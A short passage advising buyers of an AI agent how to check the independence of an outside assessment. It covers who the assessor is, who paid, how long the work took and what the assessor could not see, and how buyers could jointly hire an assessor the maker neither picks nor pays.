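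The buyer could ask the maker for any outside assessment of its agent, along with the assessor's name, who paid, how long the work took and what the assessor couldn't see. The buyer could also ask to speak to the assessor without the maker present. If no assessment exists, several buyers could hire an assessor together and share the cost, so the maker would neither choose nor pay the person judging its staff.
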